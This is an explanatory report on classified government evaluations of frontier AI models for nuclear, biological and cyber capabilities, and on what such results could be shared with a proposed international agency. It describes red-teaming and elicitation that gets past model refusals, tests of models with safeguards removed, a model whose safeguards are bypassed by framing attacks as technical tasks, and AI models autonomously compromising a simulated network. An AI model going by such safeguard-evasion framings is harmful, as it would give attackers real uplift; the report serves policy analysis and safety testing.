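# Classified national-security AI evaluations and what can be shared with an international agency

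## Classified AI testing and the bodies that would use its results

Classified AI evaluations are government tests of whether an AI model can help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, or break into well-defended computer systems. Some of the questions, the marking or the results are secret by law. The tests cover frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Several governments have set up national institutes to test such models. Diplomats and researchers have proposed an international agency to assess AI risks or check compliance with an agreement, which would want to know what the secret tests found.

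Suppose a national institute tests an unreleased model, finds that it gives a small team serious help with a nuclear weapon, and reports this to an international body. The body's members include countries with no weapons scientists of their own and at least one rival of the country that ran the test. They ask for the evidence, but national law forbids the institute to share the test questions, the model's replies or the specialists' marks. The body has to decide whether to act on the institute's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

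Two allied governments faced a mild version of this in December 2026. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use, but gave no details. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported the British side a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He declined to name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were not public to the NSA.

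OpenAI and Anthropic then identified themselves as the discoverers in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had reported them to the US government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

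A third country has a fair amount of evidence for the claim. An allied agency has publicly vouched for it, and both companies have acted on it at their own expense, moving the switch to newer encryption on their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. But the NCSC has kept its own deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse's remarks, as Martin reported them, don't establish whether British cryptographers reworked the mathematics or relied on the American account. A cautious government would probably believe that something is wrong but still not know which of its systems are exposed. This is an easy case, because a competent recipient could check the mathematics of a cipher flaw if given it, whereas help with a weapon is hard to establish even for people who have the whole file.

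### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, which in this report means what it can contribute to nuclear, biological or cyber harm. Testers write questions or tasks, run the model on them, grade the output, and compare the score with a threshold. The threshold is the level of measured capability at which a government or company treats the model as dangerous enough to trigger some action.

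A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out its full ability. They may rewrite the prompts, give the model software tools, let it try many times, or obtain a version from the developer without the usual refusals. If a model succeeds on 5 per cent of independent attempts at a hacking task, a single attempt will most likely show nothing, but twenty attempts will produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Two honest teams could therefore report opposite results for the same model. Repetition helps less in weapons design, where a user with twenty different answers may be unable to tell which is right. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, add that changing the prompt alone can shift results significantly, and that at the time of writing nobody knew how to build evaluations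 that are valid, reliable and comprehensive.

A government most wants to know a model's uplift, how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a similar person working without it. To measure uplift directly, testers would randomly split volunteers into two groups and give only one group the model. In a hypothetical trial where 4 of 40 novices finished the task without the model and 14 of 40 finished with it, the uplift would be 25 percentage points. A question-and-answer test does not measure uplift, because a model can score well on a biology exam and still be of little use to a novice who struggles with laboratory work.

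The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, holds that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti would rather start from evidence that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon, and work backwards to a test that is feasible to run. However, a failed test is reassuring only if the testers tried thoroughly to elicit the capability, and someone who receives a one-line result cannot see whether they did.

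### Who can mark the answers

Judging whether an AI model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct requires knowing how the weapons work, and in the United States the government and its contractors hold most of that knowledge. The national laboratories that developed the atomic bomb remain central to the country's nuclear deterrent, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. A model might derive a correct design detail from public physics, but a company's own testers could not distinguish it from a plausible mistake. An expert who recognized the detail as correct would reveal a secret by confirming it.

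Anthropic acknowledges in an account of its nuclear safeguards that nuclear risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone, so it brought in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile. Starting in April 2024, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous information out of the company's Claude models. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

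After a year of this, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, written at a classification level that the company's staff could receive. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The NNSA could not release its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on several hundred artificial prompts. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Harmful conversations are rare in live traffic, where the classifier did raise false alarms over people discussing events in the Middle East. A company without access to the secret material therefore got a useful way to spot a topic, but not evidence on whether Claude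 could help anyone build a bomb.

Biology tests draw on both public and government-held knowledge. Much of what is known about pathogens is in open journals, and university or company scientists can grade a good part of a biology test. Governments also hold records of old weapons programmes (the United States ended its offensive one in 1969), some biodefence work, and intelligence on what particular groups have tried and where they got stuck. That intelligence is directly relevant to uplift, because help is most valuable at the step where people fail. Grading needs secrets least in cyber tests, since graders only have to see whether the model got into the network.

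### Classified, hazardous and confidential information

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The United States uses three levels, based on the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance is a government's decision, usually after a background investigation, that a person may see material up to a given level. Need to know is a separate requirement, so an analyst with a Top Secret clearance may not read about warhead design unless the job requires it.

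A post at an international organisation does not give someone a security clearance or a need to know. Some material is even harder to share. Restricted Data, the US category for nuclear-weapons information, is classified by statute from the moment it exists. When a document is under originator control, a recipient needs the consent of the body that produced it before passing it on.

A lot of information is kept secret without being classified by a government. A virologist may leave a dangerous step out of a paper. A company may withhold a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or the prompts that defeated its safeguards, because competitors would like to have them. The kind of secret determines whom an international agency has to ask for it. Only a government can release what it has classified, and an official who does so without authority risks prison. Whoever holds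 hazardous but unclassified findings can largely decide whether to share them, and a company can share its commercial secrets freely or under a confidentiality agreement. One test report may contain all three kinds, so the agency may need the developer's agreement as well as the government's permission. The encryption case of December 2026 shows that the kinds can be hard to tell apart. Whitehouse spoke of classified channels between governments, while the companies spoke of consulting the US government on disclosure, which is consistent with either formal classification or a voluntary decision to withhold a dangerous method.

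### The institutes and the agencies behind them

In the United States, the national institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, which a classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 also requires.

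Most of the secrets that such tests draw on belong to agencies other than CAISI. CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department (which includes the NSA), the Energy Department and ten national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. A foreign partner that asks CAISI for the basis of a nuclear finding may therefore need information that only the Energy Department can release.

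Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, and it says its tasks include sharing findings with allies. It too is a science body that works with secret agencies. The government says AISI's partners include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ.

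### An agency that does not yet exist

No international agency has the power to test AI models, and the closest existing bodies are advisory. The United Nations General Assembly has created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for states, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that its job is to assess how AI is affecting economies and societies. National institutes also cooperate through an International Network, which has no authority over its members.

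On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop it within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

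Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, is calling for talks to start, and "independent evaluation" could still mean anything from reading national reports to running tests. He described the imbalance that makes the question hard in Bridgetown, where he said that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. He also said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Most members of a global body would be receiving secret findings produced by others.

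Researchers have proposed going further. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes. It would harmonise and monitor national regimes, and states without a certified regime could not import advanced AI chips. Scholefield and colleagues propose an international network of institutes that would oversee audits of models and have authority to pause development. Among the proposals they review, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would confine the largest projects to a single multinational laboratory, and Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would write a framework convention that bars anyone from building AI above a level of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safeguards exist.

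Most of these schemes start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because outsiders can count chips and data centres without learning any weapons secrets. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ operations (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI). Belfield puts GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, which is above every threshold in that range. Because these thresholds cover all frontier models, they can't be used to identify the dangerous ones. That requires capability evaluations, which involve classified material.

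How much of it an agency would need depends on the job that states give it. Its possible tasks are these:

- Warning governments that a dangerous capability has appeared. Speed matters more than proof here. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A warning that spent a year in committee would arrive after the capability did.
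- Scientific assessment, the kind of work the UN panel does. Assessors have to weigh one result against others, so they need to know about the elicitation, the graders and the number of attempts as well as the verdict.
- Setting standards for how to test. This calls for knowledge of which methods work, and for comparatively little about any particular model.
- Certification that a model, or a country's system of regulation, meets a standard. AISI itself has warned that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues report. Miotti and Wasil would nonetheless put the burden on developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, which means that a secret test would have to support a negative: that the model does not give serious help, however hard someone tries.
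- Findings of non-compliance against a state or a company. In Belfield's scheme a state could lose its supply of advanced chips. The accused would contest the finding and ask to see the evidence, and other governments would have to defend the penalty at home without having seen it themselves.

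## What is secret in a nuclear, a biological and a cyber test

The evidence behind a secret finding has several parts, and a government may be free to share some of them with an agency that asks. Testers start from a threat scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what that person already has, and what harm they are trying to do. From the scenario they write test items, the questions or tasks that the model will face. Elicitation comes next, and each run leaves a transcript of everything the testers typed and the model produced. Graders score the transcript against reference answers, and officials compare the score with the threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, somebody has to fix the problem, usually a developer by adding a safeguard or a software maker by repairing a flaw that the model found.

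| Part | Why a government or company may keep it secret | What release would give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | It can draw on intelligence about what real groups have tried | The routes that officials watch and, by omission, the ones they don't |
| Test items | The choice of questions shows which steps specialists consider hard | A list of the problems to solve |
| Reference answers | They may contain weapons data or hazardous methods | The missing knowledge itself |
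| Elicitation method | It includes prompts and tools that got past the model's refusals | A way to make the same model help |
| Model transcripts | They may contain correct instructions or newly found flaws | Working material, above all if graders have marked it |
| Scores | Marks on single items confirm which answers are right | The name of the most useful model, and a check on its answers |
| Threshold | Its wording can give away which step holds attackers back | Little, if the wording is general |
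| Fixes | They show what a safeguard looks for, or where software is still broken | A way around the safeguard, or a target that nobody has repaired |

Some of these parts are harmless alone but dangerous together. Suppose a model gives twenty different answers to a weapons-design question and one of them is right. A reader without the expertise has a one-in-twenty chance of picking it. If the government announces only that one answer was right, those odds stay the same, although the reader now knows there is a right answer to look for. If it releases the transcript with the graders' marks, it reveals which answer is right, even though the model worked from public physics and the graders only marked each answer right or wrong. A laboratory might therefore agree to release a total score but not the individual marks. A perfect total would still be a problem, because it would confirm every answer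 to anyone who can put the same questions to the same model.

Secrecy also protects the test itself. Once test items circulate, developers may train on them, deliberately or because a web scrape picked them up, and later scores become a poor measure of what a model can do. This would be true even if every member of an international agency had a clearance, and it gives testers a reason to be wary of any recipient that intends to publish.

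### Nuclear: what left the Top Secret environment

The reference answers are the hardest part of a nuclear AI test to share. Scientific American reports that the archive the US Energy Department plans to search with AI includes results from classified experiments and weapons tests. Reference answers built on those results would be Restricted Data from the moment someone wrote them down.

The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-documented case of such a setting producing something useful. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning they tried to make it fail, and then the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that was due to run until February 2025. Axios reported in November 2024 that Anthropic was not disclosing the findings because of their sensitivity, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations that could run their own tests. Anthropic's later public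 account of the project doesn't give a result for either model.

The NNSA then wrote the list of risk indicators, which separates conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is reportedly controlled but not classified, so the government limits who may handle it but does not require a clearance. An attacker who had the list could reword questions to avoid the indicators. But it would not teach them much about how a weapon works, which is probably why the NNSA could share it.

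To turn the list into a tested classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results back. NNSA staff then checked whether each result matched the correct label. They repeated this process several times. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

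If there were exactly 300 prompts, the published percentages suggest that about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless. The classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first wrongly reported that harmless conversations had been labelled harmful. It later carried a correction that 5.2 per cent of the harmful conversations had been labelled benign.

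Zero false alarms in 81 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6 per cent of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 81 of them about one time in twenty. Across a million harmless conversations, it would raise 36,000 false alarms. So the test can't show how the tool behaves at the scale of a public chatbot. In live use, the tool did flag some harmless conversations about the news, though Anthropic says a second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. Anthropic also reports that the tool caught some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is better evidence than the synthetic prompts, although the red-teamers were using deliberately alarming requests and weren't trying to evade the tool.

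Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, asked whether any of this would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks Anthropic's promise is "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to guard (AI Now Institute, *Anthropic has a plan*).

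Anthropic argues for the programme on the grounds that reactors and weapons share the same physics and that models are becoming more capable, so somebody has to keep checking. This answers Khlaaf only in part, because it gives a reason to prepare for later models but does not show that the Claude of 2025 could have helped anyone. But Khlaaf's premise is also open to doubt. A model might assemble something dangerous from scattered public sources, or work out a step that no document in its training data spells out. In November 2026, OpenAI's models did original research to break into a test network, which makes it harder to assume that training data limits what a model can do, although software, unlike a warhead design, gives immediate feedback on a wrong guess. NNSA staff know what Claude produced and could say who was closer to the truth about the models they tested, but they have not done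 so in public. Outsiders therefore know a filter's error rates but have no measurement of the danger it is meant to prevent.

Other developers have tested without the secret material. OpenAI used only unclassified information in its 2024 nuclear tests of o1, and acknowledged in the model's system card (the safety report published with the model) that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require work with the Energy Department. A low score on an unclassified test is reassuring only about the steps that public information covers. An agency could substitute such a test for the secret one only if someone with a clearance had checked that the results of the two track each other.

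Even a developer with access to the NNSA publishes little about nuclear risks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks and about twelve on biological ones. The company's card for its September models has no nuclear section.

### Biology: secrecy by judgment

Most of the sensitive information in a biological test was never classified. The methods are in journals and theses, where a capable student could find many of them one at a time. The danger comes from knowing which methods are relevant, what order to use them in and what to do when a step fails. A good set of test items with reference answers gives the reader much of that knowledge, even if every answer has been in print for years.

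No statute makes such a document secret, so the author decides whether to withhold it by judging the hazard. An author who thinks the risk is acceptable can share the document, subject to export controls and contracts. If the author refuses, the agency can't appeal to a classification authority or wait for a declassification date. It also can't assume that two institutes would withhold the same information.

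Published uplift trials give an idea of where developers draw the line between public and secret. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Participants in that trial had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 members, recruited through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The set-up can be public because it teaches an attacker nothing. The rubric is more sensitive because a list of the key steps, with points for each, would be a fair outline of the plan.

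An outsider can tell from the set-up alone that such a trial is small. Suppose each plan either passed or failed, and that 3 of 10 people passed without the model and 7 of 10 with it. The measured uplift would be 40 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 per cent of the time. The real trial was more sensitive than this example because detailed grading gives more information about each participant than a pass or fail. However, it measured only planning on paper over two days.

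Developers now report biological results mainly by saying whether a model meets a named threshold. Anthropic's two thresholds are "CB-1", for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and "CB-2", for models that could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 met the first threshold but not the second. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the same judgment with "some uncertainty".

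A foreign government could act on these statements to some extent, since they specify the kind of attacker and weapon and express uncertainty. The September card also describes human-run and automated tests over more than ten pages, so a biologist can form a view of the method. But the accompanying August risk report is public only in a redacted version, and the company decided what to redact. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the tests, because Anthropic gives the less restricted version of the model only to vetted users. The version it sells to the public, Claude Fable 5.1, has filters that block risky biology, so an institute testing it would mostly be measuring the filters.

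Government results on biology often reach the public through model cards published by the developer whose model was tested. The Opus 4.6 card, for example, has an entry of less than a page on biological red-teaming with CAISI, the US institute. An international agency would want the institute's account as well, though I see nothing sinister in the developer publishing the results, since it owns the model and has confidentiality claims of its own.

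### Cyber: an open report and an expiring secret

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in December 2026 how much of a cyber test a government can publish. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model practises attacks. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path put there by its builders for models to find.

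GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model that AISI tested before its release, took over the network in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Because AISI published the number of runs, readers can judge how strong the evidence is. A model with a success rate below 78 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so GPT-6.2 Astra's high success rate under these conditions is unlikely to be luck.

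AISI also published the test conditions. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were switched off, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats from the technical report: nobody was defending the network, its software lacked the latest patches, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Even this unusually full report contains no figure for uplift, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But AISI also describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026), and says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different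 prompting.

This openness is possible partly because the victim is fictional and partly because judging success requires no secret answer key. The threshold was also public. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, among other criteria, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, and AISI concluded that its results support that rating. A foreign agency could check all of this reasoning, but to rerun the test it would need the range and would have to ask OpenAI for a copy of the model with its safeguards off.

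Cyber results go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote. A model had first completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended network, only in April. Older test items also lose their value. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test built on software flaws, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. AISI put the gap between closed models and those that anyone can download at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 but more recently at 4 to 7, which leaves officials less time to clear a classified finding for release.

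The most sensitive part of a cyber test is any unpatched flaw the model finds in real software. The model's transcript records the flaw, sometimes with a working method of attack. In an article on Techdirt, Renee Dudley and Doris Burke of ProPublica describe an internal Microsoft presentation from May 2026 on the flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finding in the company's code. In April alone, the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, a widely used program for sharing documents at work. A manager said that they were coming in faster than engineers could patch them. Anyone who obtained that list in May could have used it to break into the systems of many offices.

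A warhead design can stay dangerous for eighty years, but the transcript of a cyber test loses most of its sensitivity once the software's maker has issued a repair and customers have installed it. An institute could therefore give an international agency the score at once and the details after the repair, much as security researchers already do with software companies. This schedule doesn't work if an intelligence agency wants to keep using the flaw, or if no quick repair exists. Replacing a weak encryption method across a country's systems takes years, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the methods behind their December discovery.

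### The American tests and who sees the results

CAISI runs tests in all three fields and draws the expertise for them from the TRAINS Taskforce, which the US government set up in November 2024. The taskforce also covers chemical security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members jointly develop evaluation methods, assess risks and carry out red-teaming. NIST and the Energy Department list ten national laboratories among the founders, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, where the country's nuclear weapons expertise is concentrated. Another, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, sent an applied research psychologist and the head of its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's update to its original announcement.

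The companies take part by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed with agreements in May 2026. According to NIST, evaluators from across the government may join a test and give feedback through the taskforce. A single result may therefore contain secrets from a company, a weapons laboratory and an intelligence agency.

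CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, most of which remain unpublished. NIST's announcement gives the number of tests completed, though some secondary accounts describe them as published. Several of the models had not been released, so publishing those results would have disclosed a company's plans along with its model's abilities. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI did publish its assessment of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model, which it found to lag in accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

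The difference could have an innocent explanation, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models and no American company's secrets were at stake. But a foreign government that sees unfavourable results about a rival's model and few about American ones can't tell whether results were withheld to protect secrets or to serve the national interest. The halt on published results in 2026 has left it with even less evidence.

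## The United States' classified benchmark and the halt on published results

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told US agencies to build a classified test of what AI models can do in a cyber attack (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Most of the order concerns network defence, but section 3 deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, 60 days to create the test and a voluntary scheme for companies to submit their models.

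### What section 3 requires

The order calls the test a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The agencies must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", which the order does not otherwise define. The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House), the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. On a strict reading, the Director chooses only the threshold. Commentators take the wording to mean that the Director also designates individual models, which makes sense because somebody has to apply the threshold.

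The agencies are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", a qualifier that lets them share very little.

Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The developer can help choose the partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to secure critical infrastructure. The section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer might decline to take part, or the review might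 be too short to find the risks.

Section 3 doesn't mention foreign governments or international bodies, and it doesn't forbid sharing with them. It also doesn't define "researchers" or "trusted partners", so an official who wanted to send an assessment to an ally could argue that the ally fits one of those terms, though the ordinary rules on classified information would still apply. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Nuclear and biological tests fall to the TRAINS Taskforce and CAISI's agreements with developers, so a foreign government that learned of a designation would not learn from it how useful the model is for those weapons.

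### From the June halt to the October refusal

A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo also wrote that some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

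The government soon showed that it could stop a model without the voluntary scheme. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that opened a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June that led to the worldwide suspension of public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a limited set of trusted partners, but the government did not name them or disclose its criteria for choosing them. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

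The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. On 3 August an unnamed White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would leave out cheaper models that anyone can download.

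Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. Its complaint expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds, so even a complete victory would show outsiders the procedure but not what the NSA measures or where it has set the thresholds.

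The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Days later, the White House science office released 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything of interest was greyed out, apart from the names of two officials in the correspondence. The two sides then reached an agreement on the request, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents.

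The October letter came with an index describing each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index. The government withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all, and said it could not release any part of them separately. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, mostly emails, told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The first of these is dated 25 June, so the government was clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework.

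One ground for withholding the framework is Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. This appears to conflict with the official's remark in August, but part of the document may be classified, or the government may have classified it later, which American rules allow under certain conditions. The letter warns of "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that matches neither the standard for Secret nor the one for Top Secret, so the level of classification is unclear. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by early November.

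### What CAISI has published since June

CAISI resumed publishing soon after the June instruction. NIST lists three assessments of Chinese models since then: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both from the Beijing company Z.ai, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. The unit has also published advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is open for comment until February 2027. The newest of these documents use the name CAISSI for the unit. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

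CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, nine days after finishing the work and less than six weeks after the reported halt, according to a CAISI notice (2026). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has 21 pages, describes each test, and gives margins of error and the computer settings used. It concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The model's safeguards refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to build working attacks when CAISI set this as a technical task.

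For comparison, CAISI also printed scores for American models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first restricted because of its hacking ability:

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known flaws in browser software | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hard computer-security challenges | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
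| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing faults in software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

CAISI published these cyber scores for American models a month after the reported instruction to stop. It tested versions of the models without the outer filters that block dangerous requests, but left in place the refusals that developers train into the models.

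NIST's list has no report devoted to an American model since June, but CAISI had published few of those before. The halt may have blocked reports on American models, but nobody outside the government knows how many.

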